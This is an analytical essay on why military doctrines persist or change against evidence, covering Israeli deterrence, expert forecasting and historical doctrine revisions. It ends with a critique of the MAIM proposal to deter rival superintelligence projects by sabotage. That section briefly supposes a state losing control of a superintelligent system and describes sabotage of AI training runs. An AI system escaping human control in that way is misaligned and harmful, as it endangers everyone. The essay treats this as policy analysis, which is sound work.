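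Shelah also objects to the strain on the economy and the army. Defence took about 7.3% of Israel's national income in 2025 and was on course to exceed 8% in 2026, while one economic institute estimated that healthy growth required holding it to 5.5%. Reservists who used to train for a month a year now serve about 100 days. Zamir himself warned the cabinet in March 2026 that the army would "collapse in on itself". Shelah also argues that occupying part of Syria pushes the new government there towards hostility, when it might have become a tolerable neighbour.

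Arad reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He divides Israel's security concept into lasting principles, each government's strategy, and the army's plans, and he argues that the principles were sound but the strategy and plans departed from them. Ministers gave the army little guidance. Over six years nobody showed the government how ready the reserves were, and the army closed tank brigades without asking ministers. He thinks the government also weakened deterrence in 2023, when its plan for the courts divided the country and its quarrels with Washington grew.

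The evidence for incoherence is strong. But the quarrels of 2023 cannot explain why Hamas decided to attack, because it had already planned to attack in autumn 2022, before Netanyahu's new government took office. The quarrels may have affected the timing. The Shin Bet named Israel's divisions as one of three reasons why Hamas attacked when it did, along with the actions of religious nationalists at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound and the treatment of Palestinian prisoners.

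Blaming a doctrine's execution rather than the doctrine itself changes a supporting assumption, which can be legitimate. An undermanned border is a failure of defence whatever one thinks of deterrence. But defenders of the doctrine have now made this argument about both 1973 and 2023. A doctrine that depends on early warning has to work with the intelligence services a country actually has, and Israel's explained away the evidence both times, despite fifty years of reforms in between. More troops might have stopped the invaders at the fence, but Hamas would still have wanted to attack. The troops would have deterred it only if they had convinced it that an attack was less likely to succeed.

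Some former officers blame deterrence more directly. In *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025), retired colonel Hanan Shai says the army had prepared to punish its enemies with precise strikes when it should have prepared to defeat them. He thinks the Turgeman committee missed this. His explanation fits the lesson Hamas took from May 2021. But decisive victories might not bring lasting quiet. Shelah points out that Israel won its greatest victory in June 1967 and was fighting again on two fronts within a year. He recommends winning quickly and then securing the result with a diplomatic arrangement.

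### What would count against prevention?

In the statements Shelah quotes, no one says what evidence would lead them to give up prevention. If Israel's enemies stay quiet, supporters can credit the strikes, and if they attack, supporters can say that Israel struck too little or too late. Prevention is in one respect even harder to test than deterrence, because once Israel has destroyed a force, nobody can find out whether the enemy would have used it.

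After a ceasefire in November 2024, Israel kept striking Hezbollah in Lebanon for more than a year, and Hezbollah did not respond. Shelah credits this quiet to the diplomatic arrangement that ended the war, along with Hezbollah's losses, the Lebanese government's opposition and the fall of Hezbollah's Syrian ally. He blames the end of the quiet on the war that Israel and the United States began against Iran in February 2026. A supporter of prevention could take the same quiet as proof that constant attacks work.

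That war is better evidence. According to Shelah, its undeclared aim was to bring down the Iranian government, and it failed. That failure counts against trying to reshape the region by force, but much less against the narrower claim that destroying an enemy's weapons makes an attack less likely, because a campaign can destroy missiles without bringing down the government.

Israel could check the narrower claim. If it is right, enemies should rebuild more slowly than Israel destroys, the gaps between major attacks should grow longer, and Israel should be able to sustain the effort for decades. Supporters could commit to figures for each. Arad proposes a similar check on the old doctrine. Every year the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, would ask how Israel's enemies see the balance of deterrence and whether the border would hold if no warning came. Such a review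 before October 2023 would at least have forced officials to consider how Hamas had interpreted the 2021 war.

A new law sponsored by Eisenkot and Yuli Edelstein, of Netanyahu's party, requires each incoming government to approve a written security strategy, which could include such tests. As Arad describes the bill, the strategy would be due within 150 days, include an examination of weaknesses, and be updated every year. It would not have to state what evidence should lead the government to abandon it. According to Shelah, the law keeps the full document secret and makes only a summary public.

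## Why do some doctrines outlast the evidence while others are replaced?

In 2022 an Israeli general described how his army might misread Hamas's preparations for an attack, and on the night of the attack he reportedly misread them in that way. Knowing about a possible mistake evidently does little to prevent it. Psychologists have looked for the reasons in how individuals and small groups treat unwelcome evidence, and political scientists in how armed forces work.

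### How beliefs shape what people see

People tend to fit new information to what they already believe. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis (1982) thought this was probably the most pervasive mental habit distorting judgements about an adversary. People overlook signs that don't fit, misread them, or explain them in whatever way least damages the belief.

Like Lakatos, Jervis did not think it was always irrational to discount evidence that contradicts a belief. The chemist Michael Polanyi wrote that results in his laboratory contradicted the laws of nature every hour, and that he would have got nowhere if he had taken each one at face value. Governments have even messier evidence. Jervis adds that people who turned out to be right about an adversary had ignored evidence that did not fit, much as people who turned out to be wrong had.

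Interpreting events to fit a belief does more harm when people don't notice they are doing it, because they then take those events as confirmation. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a rival is bluffing and then receives ten reports that are equally likely whether or not the rival is bluffing. She should still be 70% sure. If she reads each report as slightly favouring her view, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, she will end up about 94% sure.

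The evidence for this kind of overconfidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments. When experimenters asked people for a range they were 90% certain contained the right answer, the range contained it only about 75% of the time. Jervis calls the evidence from political cases much weaker, though suggestive.

He also describes errors that people have reasons to keep. In the 1930s British leaders feared that Germany would destroy London at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War and nobody produced a competing study. Germany had built its air force mainly to support its army, but the Royal Air Force had little wish to discover this because it owed its own independence to the belief in strategic bombing. Politicians who wanted to conciliate Hitler could cite the threat to argue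 that war would be too destructive, and their opponents could use it to demand more aircraft.

Jervis concludes that these interests explain much of the error. Another possible explanation is that people on both sides remembered the same raids. But their interests do help explain why nobody checked a figure on which so much policy depended, since everyone who might have corrected it had a use for it.

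### What experts did when their forecasts failed

It is hard to tell from one event whether someone judged badly. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses it. He may have judged poorly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts and check, for example, whether generals win about 70% of the battles in which they give themselves a 70% chance.

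The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for experts on politics and economics. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he studied 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. He typically asked them how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining. The project ran for almost 20 years, so he could check the forecasts against what happened. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did barely better than if they had given every outcome the same probability. They did much better than a group of undergraduates, however.

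Tetlock also recorded how the experts explained their failures. Many said they had been almost right, which can be a fair reply. Someone who expected Quebec to leave Canada could point out that the 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point. But almost no one applied the same reasoning to a rival's forecast. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, a claim that nobody can refute unless it comes with a new date. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, the experts who relied on one big idea still did worse than the rest.

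He called these experts hedgehogs, and he called those who combined many small and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate, from the odds experts had given beforehand, how much a surprise should have changed their minds. Foxes moved about 59% of that amount, and hedgehogs about 19%. In the earlier example, where an attack should cut confidence in deterrence from 50% to 33%, a fox's confidence would fall to about 40% and a hedgehog's to about 47%. Some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) reports a similar pattern. All types of expert clung to failed beliefs, but those who liked simple, final explanations did so more.

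Foxes had weaknesses too. When Tetlock asked experts to divide a question into many detailed scenarios, the foxes found so many of them plausible that their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. Although individual hedgehogs did badly, the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs erred in different directions. An organisation that recruits and promotes people who share one big idea loses this benefit of averaging.

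These were survey answers with little at stake, so officials who have to act on their forecasts might take more care, but they might also defend those forecasts harder. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement whose members help them come up with excuses.

### Did a failed prophecy make believers more fervent?

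The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the believers decided that their goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood, and they began to seek recruits, whom they had previously avoided. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that followers who had given up too much to admit a mistake could reduce the discomfort by persuading others to agree with them.

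*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's followers had published her messages in magazines, courted a book publisher and pressed teenagers to join. The notes also show how much the researchers interfered. One of them, Riecken, let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he dismissed Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

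The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and none of them defends the prophecy. Researchers who studied other groups whose prophecies failed, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts.

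Kelly's case is strongest on recruitment and interference, where he can cite the researchers themselves. His claim that belief dissolved depends on counting only the prophecy and the explanation for its failure as the belief. But Martin kept channelling messages from aliens for decades, and her chief follower suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to this deepening commitment, and that flaws in one study damage dissonance theory less than Kelly seems to think. Laboratory experiments also support the theory.

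In Lakatos's terms, Martin gave up a prediction and kept her core belief. Her case suggests that people can quietly forget a failed prediction while keeping the belief that produced it. It no longer supports the idea that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent.

### Who changes a military doctrine?

Whether an armed force revises its doctrine also depends on who has the power to make it do so. Posen argues that armed forces left to themselves prefer to attack and dislike change because it upsets their routines, so a new doctrine usually comes from civilians who fear a threat or have just suffered a defeat. He found this concern with the balance of power more useful than organisational habits for explaining French, British and German doctrine between the world wars. For example, according to Jervis, the Royal Air Force resisted the idea that fighters could stop bombers, and a civilian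 minister, Thomas Inskip, saw that new technology had made it possible.

*Contemporary American Military Innovation*, in Small Wars Journal, contrasts Posen's emphasis on civilians with Stephen Rosen's emphasis on competition within a military service. In Rosen's account, respected senior officers change a doctrine by protecting younger officers who think differently and giving them a path to promotion. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), in the same journal, notes that he expected this to happen mainly in peacetime and often to take decades, while war allows only smaller adaptations. Rosen also found that civilians had little influence and that tight budgets did not make innovation harder.

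In *Imagining War*, Kier (1999) rejected the assumption that armed forces naturally prefer to attack. She argued that politicians set limits, such as how long conscripts serve, and that an army's culture determines what its officers think they can do within those limits. When France cut military service to one year in 1928, its generals concluded that soldiers with so little training could fight only on the defensive, though officers from a different military culture might have disagreed. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objected that France and Britain had carried out their doctrine badly, and that the doctrine itself did not cause the defeat of 1940. Defenders of Israel's old doctrine also blame its execution rather than the doctrine itself.

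| Account | When doctrine should change | Who should lead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posen | After a defeat, or as a threat grows | Civilians, often with help from a dissenting officer | Officers change it themselves with little outside pressure |
| Rosen | In peacetime, as younger officers rise | Respected senior officers | Civilians impose a major change quickly |
| Kier | When new limits meet an existing culture | Officers, within limits set by politicians | Forces with different cultures respond to the same limits in the same way |

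Three doctrines that did change give a rough test of these accounts.

### The Royal Navy adopts convoys

On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. In April its submarines sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, and roughly one in four of the ocean-going ships that left Britain never returned. The Royal Navy sent merchant ships out alone along patrolled routes and hunted for the submarines. It already escorted troopships in convoys, but the Admiralty, which ran the navy, refused to do the same for merchant ships. Its officers argued that a convoy would make a bigger target, that merchant captains could not keep formation, and that ports could not cope with so many ships arriving at once. Above all, they thought they had too few escorts.

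That last objection depended on a misleading number. Each week the Admiralty published a count of ships entering and leaving British ports, about 2,500 in each direction. It wanted to reassure neutral shipowners, so it included small coastal vessels and counted them again at each port they visited. Nobody could have escorted 5,000 sailings a week. Commander Reginald Henderson, who worked on anti-submarine measures, obtained better figures from the Ministry of Shipping. Only about 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, and about as many left, so the published count had exaggerated the task nearly twentyfold.

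It had also hidden the danger. If submarines sank 25 ocean-going ships in a week, that was 0.5% of the published sailings but nearly 10% of the real ones.

Henderson also had evidence that convoys worked. Ships carrying coal to France had sailed in escorted groups since February, because the French badly needed the coal. By the end of April they had made about 2,600 voyages, and five ships had been lost. A sceptic could reply that the Channel crossing was short, while an Atlantic convoy would spend days in danger.

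The objection that convoys make bigger targets was also mistaken, because in a large ocean a convoy is barely easier to find than a single ship. If a submarine can spot one ship from ten miles away, it can spot a convoy two miles wide from about eleven. Twenty ships in a convoy therefore give it little more than one chance of a sighting, compared with twenty if they sail separately. Once it finds the convoy, it can usually sink only one or two ships before the rest have passed or the escorts attack.

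The head of the anti-submarine division recommended convoys on 26 April, and Admiral John Jellicoe, the navy's professional head, approved them the next day. A trial convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May and reached Britain without loss. Over the rest of the war, submarines sank well under 1% of the ships in ocean convoys and roughly ten times that share of the ships that sailed alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of convoys, because submarine captains sought easier targets. But total sinkings also fell, to about 290,000 tons in November.

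David Lloyd George, the prime minister, later took the credit. He had been pressing the Admiralty and visited it on 30 April, but Jellicoe had approved the change three days earlier. The navy may have acted because it knew Lloyd George was coming. The United States had also entered the war on 6 April, and its destroyers eased the shortage of escorts. The evidence was probably the main cause, since the corrected count removed the main objection, and political pressure made it harder to delay. Posen's account fits the pressure and the threat. The case doesn't contradict Rosen's account, because convoys were an old method and he expected wars to produce such adaptations, but the change involved no new promotion path and took three months. The navy's culture helps explain why it resisted convoys, since officers thought of hunting as bold and escorting as passive, but it doesn't explain why the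 navy gave in.

### From massive retaliation to flexible response

In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely mainly on its ability to retaliate with great force, at places of its own choosing. This doctrine, called massive retaliation, held that the threat of nuclear bombing would deter even limited attacks. It also saved money by allowing President Dwight Eisenhower to reduce the army from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960.

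Early theorists of deterrence had very little evidence. Knopf (2013) explains in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence* that there had been no nuclear war between armed rivals to study and the Soviet government was highly secretive, so the theorists reasoned about what any rational opponent would do. One of them, William Kaufmann, worked out what would make a threat credible. Critics argued that once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, nobody would believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over a minor attack. The Soviet test of a long-range missile in 1957 strengthened this argument.

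No event refuted massive retaliation. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, and Eisenhower's supporters could credit his threats for that. Eisenhower also thought that any war between the two sides in Europe would become nuclear, whatever they intended, so he considered preparing for a limited war there a waste of money.

The doctrine's main military opponent was Maxwell Taylor, who led the army from 1955 to 1959 while it lost soldiers and money. After retiring he published *The Uncertain Trumpet*, which called for a strategy of flexible response, with forces able to meet an attack at any level so that a president would not have to choose between surrender and nuclear war. John F. Kennedy adopted the idea, won the 1960 election, and made Taylor his military adviser and later the country's most senior officer.

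The doctrine changed mainly because new leaders took over, helped by a rival service that wanted its budget back. Evidence became more important after the decision. Planners had long assumed that the Soviet army's 175 divisions would overwhelm any defence without nuclear weapons. Analysts working for Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, found that many of these divisions were far below full strength, and that even a full one was much smaller than an American division with its supporting troops. Counting unlike divisions as equals had made a non-nuclear defence look impossible, an error similar to the one in the shipping figures of 1917.

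NATO adopted flexible response only in December 1967. Some European governments feared that preparing for a conventional war would lead Moscow to think the United States did not intend to use nuclear weapons. France, the firmest opponent, had left the military command the year before. Historians still dispute how much American war plans changed. Posen's account fits best of the three, because civilians made the change as a threat grew and took the idea from a dissenting general. Under Kier's account, we would expect the army and the air force to judge the same threat differently. They did, but their budgets gave them reason to disagree anyway.

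A later revision did respond to evidence about the opponent. According to Knopf, Soviet military writings that emerged by the 1970s did not share the common Western assumption that fighting a nuclear war could serve no useful purpose. The Carter administration decided that American planners had been assuming Soviet leaders thought as they did. It aimed more weapons at what it thought those leaders valued most, the Communist Party elite and its means of control. This changed a supporting assumption but kept the belief that threats deter. Jervis thought the administration had stopped its analysis at a point convenient for the analysts. Soviet leaders who believed their own claims of popular support might expect the party to recover after a war, and the new threat would then frighten them less than Washington hoped.

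### The US Army replaces Active Defense

After Vietnam, the US Army refocused on defending West Germany. General William DePuy, who ran its new training and doctrine command, studied the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which the two sides lost more tanks in under three weeks than the US Army had in Europe. He concluded that the next war would be very destructive and that its first battle might decide it. His 1976 manual described an Active Defense, in which outnumbered American units would move sideways along the front to meet the main attack and destroy it with concentrated fire.

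Officers and civilian critics objected almost at once. Some thought the manual too defensive. Others pointed out that Soviet forces planned to attack in successive waves, and that a defender who used everything to stop the first would have little left for the second. Donn Starry, who had helped write the manual, then took command of a corps in Germany. When he had to plan how he would actually fight there, he found that the later waves would probably overwhelm his troops.

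In 1977 Starry succeeded DePuy and began to revise the doctrine. The new manual, published in August 1982, introduced AirLand Battle. Commanders were to use aircraft, missiles and artillery to strike the later waves far behind the front while they fought the first wave, and to counter-attack whenever they could.

No war had tested either doctrine. Starry relied on exercises, calculations and studies of Soviet practice. Senior officials had dismissed similar evidence when the Sigma games predicted failure in Vietnam, but Starry, who found the weakness this time, soon had the authority to rewrite the manual. A rising defence budget and new weapons later made deep attacks more practical, but he had identified the problem before most of the money arrived.

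Rosen's account fits well, because senior officers led the change in peacetime and civilians played a supporting part. The change took six years, less than he would expect. Officers who thought this way got a better route to promotion only after the doctrine had changed, when the army opened an advanced school for planners in 1983 under one of the manual's authors. Posen could cite the defeat in Vietnam and the growing Soviet threat in support of his account. Officers' dislike of a defensive manual fits both his view that armies prefer to attack and Kier's view that cultures differ.

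Replacing a doctrine also does not prove that the new one is better. American forces used many of the ideas of AirLand Battle in 1991 to defeat Iraq, a much weaker enemy, in open desert. Nobody knows whether the same ideas would have been enough to stop the Soviet army in Germany.

### When revision succeeds

Doctrines that survived contrary evidence are usually remembered because they ended badly. Historians seldom write about a doctrine that officers rightly kept after one misleading setback, so these cases, like the studies of failed deterrence, cannot be used to estimate how often doctrines outlast the evidence. Kelly found the opposite bias in research on failed prophecies. Scholars had concluded that religious groups usually survive them, partly because surviving groups are easier to find. Of five groups that one influential review counted as survivors, two had collapsed immediately.

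The three successful revisions are also famous cases, so what they have in common can only suggest a hypothesis about why doctrines change. It helps to compare them with doctrines that survived, and with the one part of American bombing doctrine that changed quickly, the belief that bombers needed no escort.

| Doctrine | Feedback | Alternative | Who with authority stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
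| Sailing merchant ships alone, 1917 | Weekly sinkings, clear once properly counted | Convoys, already in use for troops and coal | Lloyd George, and naval leaders who faced blame for defeat |
| Massive retaliation | Little | Taylor's flexible response | Kennedy, and Taylor's army |
| Active Defense | Exercises and calculations | Attacks on the later waves | Starry, who had to make the defence work |
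| Bombers without escorts, 1943 | Heavy losses within weeks | Long-range fighters | Air commanders who wanted to continue the campaign |
| Bombing North Vietnam | Slow and disputed | None that officials thought would save the South | Few |
| Israel's belief that Hamas was deterred | Quiet periods that fitted either view | A costly change of policy towards Gaza | Few |

Fast, clear feedback makes it harder to blame a doctrine's failures on bad luck or timing. It does not seem essential, because policymakers abandoned massive retaliation without it. But where it was missing, whether a doctrine survived depended more on elections and careers than on whether it was right.

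An alternative was ready in all four cases of change. People can accept that a doctrine has failed and still follow it if they see nothing else to do, as some American officials did in 1964. The navy could adopt convoys within weeks partly because it already knew how to run them. An organisation that waits for a doctrine to fail before developing a replacement will probably keep the failed doctrine longer.

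In each case where a doctrine changed, someone with the authority to change it also stood to gain. Henderson was right about the shipping figures, but as a commander he could not order convoys. This combination of authority and gain can also produce change without learning, because someone who gains from a new doctrine has reason to want it regardless of the evidence. Taylor's army would have benefited from flexible response even if massive retaliation had been working.

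## What would refute the doctrine of deterring a rival's superintelligence?

Unlike the doctrines described so far, which were official policy before the evidence turned against them, the newest deterrence doctrine is still a proposal that no government has openly adopted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. Since no ministry has yet built its budget around MAIM, its supporters are still free to say what would change their minds.

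### From spying to missile strikes

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if only one state had it, that state might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines, block their missiles and dictate terms to everyone. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals stand to lose either way, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to disable the project before it is finished. If every state expects this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

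The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their own successors. Its example is a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies only sped up progress tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed.

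States could interfere with such a project in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
3. Attack data centres or their power plants openly by computer, or delete code.
4. Strike data centres or power plants physically.
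5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They compare the standoff between AI rivals to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that both would stay vulnerable. They argue that states should likewise agree not to fortify their data centres.

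Several other measures would keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which actions would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they would not need missiles, and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They would also accept inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving states time and reason to agree on verification.

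### Is it a forecast or a plan?

MAIM combines a claim that states can already cripple one another's AI projects, and will do so if they feel threatened enough, with advice to organise this situation through agreed warnings and inspections. The advice could still be good if the claim is wrong because governments have not yet noticed the danger, provided they would behave more safely once they had. Even if the claim is right, the advice could be bad if explicit threats made a war more likely.

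MAIM's proponents have been inconsistent about when the description applies. The abstract of their paper states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but elsewhere the paper says that it "could emerge". In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Replying beneath their essay, a defender of the MAIM paper agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats MAIM as a forecast.

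The evidence that could refute the doctrine depends on whether MAIM is meant to describe the present or the near future. If it describes the present, anyone can check whether governments now behave as if they feared sabotage. Nothing governments do today can contradict the claim that MAIM may soon describe the world, so that claim needs a date or a triggering event to be testable.

It also helps to divide the doctrine into separate claims:

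1. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time to act.
2. They would find its success intolerable.
3. Sabotage would delay it enough to matter.
4. Fear of sabotage would restrain the state behind the project.
5. Any conflict would stay limited.

A state that can see a rival's project, cannot tolerate it and is able to delay it will probably attack it. That attack would be sabotage, whereas deterrence requires the prospect of an attack to change what the rival does beforehand.

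### Seeing a rival's progress in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to see. He gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model called R1 in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers had on theirs. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

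Governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new design and act too late. Arnold adds that a foreign intelligence service would have many places to watch, because at least a dozen American companies are building advanced models, and that a breakthrough might take only days. Spying could also lead to theft, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the technology too.

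The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, thinks the main problem is deciding what to look for. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, so there is no separate act to forbid. Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and they keep adding abilities after training. A state could approach fully automating AI research in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

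MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But before inspections begin, a state may be unable to tell whether a rival has crossed the line that the threat is meant to enforce.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help, is a usable red line because it would be hard to mistake for anything else. They report that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

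The doctrine's proponents also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid. But as with other attacks that never happened, the threat may not be the reason, since a rival may not have wanted to black out the United States in peacetime.

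The claim that rivals can see each other's progress in time to act is already partly testable. After each major release, an intelligence service can compare the model with its earlier estimate of what the rival could build. The surprise over DeepSeek suggests that American intelligence failed one test, though R1 was nowhere near superintelligence and an intelligence recursion might be easier to notice. Repeated surprises would count against MAIM, and a record of accurate estimates would support it.

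### Is a rival's lead intolerable?

Wildeford and Delaney question whether superintelligence would bring world domination. Between 2022 and 2025 China stayed roughly six months behind the United States, and neither country made a sudden leap. A country that fell behind could probably steal the leader's model. It might also protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to retaliate.

James Fearon, who wrote about selection effects in crises, makes a similar argument about nuclear forces. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND on the risks of a US-China race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a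 superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But the paper adds that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

Governments might also fail to recognise a real danger. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, leaders would have to be confident enough in a theory about future AI to risk a war over it.

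Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become decisive once a recursion began. They also argue that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, and that attitudes will change as the danger becomes clear. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but this doesn't show how soon attitudes towards AI will change. If AI systems were running most research at the leading companies and rival governments still treated this as ordinary commerce, the claim would be hard to defend.

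Theft is harder to interpret. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that stealing a model could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But China would have good commercial reasons to steal American models even if it had never considered superintelligence. If every theft counts as evidence for MAIM, ordinary industrial espionage will appear to confirm it.

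### How much would sabotage delay?

Large AI projects have obvious weak points. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, which come from a fragile supply chain and sit in buildings that satellites can see. Security at most companies is poor. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still bribe an employee, hack the computers or sabotage the site during construction.

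MIRI accepts that attackers could do damage but doubts they could do enough. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore a saved copy. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Attackers would find it even harder to destroy chips spread across many sites and companies, since operators could turn off the power once they noticed an attack.

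MIRI's author has also watched tabletop exercises in which players represented the American and Chinese governments. The two teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. As in the Sigma war games on Vietnam, the players could only guess how the real governments would respond, and here they also had to guess how the AI systems would behave. MIRI calls the sample limited.

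How much delay is enough depends on what the attacker wants. If the leader is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months erases the lead without stopping the project. The attacker might use the time to negotiate or to overtake the leader, but would gain little if the leader sabotaged the attacker's project in return. MAIM's supporters could make their claim testable by saying how long a delay they expect from each type of attack. The time companies take to recover from accidents, power failures and interrupted training runs would give outsiders some idea of how much delay a saboteur could cause.

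### Would fear of sabotage stop anyone?

The strongest objection to MAIM comes from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue.

Even sabotage that usually works may not deter a rival. Suppose a project costs 10 units, success is worth 1,000, and sabotage has a 95% chance of ruining it. The expected payoff is 5% of 1,000, or 50, which is five times the cost. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the project not worth attempting.

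A threat of punishment could deter the leader. If the rival also threatens other assets worth 100, and the leader thinks there is an even chance that it will carry out the threat, the expected loss rises from 10 to 60, which exceeds the expected gain of 50. But the rival is then threatening the most severe step on the escalation ladder, which carries the greatest risk of a wider war. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, though it grants that, even for an enormous prize, cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail.

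Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. They argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that threats aimed at recursion might steer it towards safer methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least learn its intentions. They do not expect any state to press on at all costs against such opposition.

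This may be sensible advice, but it makes the doctrine harder to refute. The original forecast was that states would not dare to bid for dominance. If slowing a bid also counts as a success, the doctrine's defenders need to say how much it must slow, and how anyone would know that sabotage slowed it.

### Keeping the conflict small

A government that can sabotage a rival's project may be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

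If states do attack, the fighting might spread. RAND researchers worry that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side wants to strike first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. They may be right, but their reply depends on comparing a race under MAIM with a race without it, and only one will happen. Beardsley and colleagues found that restraint is associated with peaceful crises, which gives some reason for caution, though they did not measure secret sabotage.

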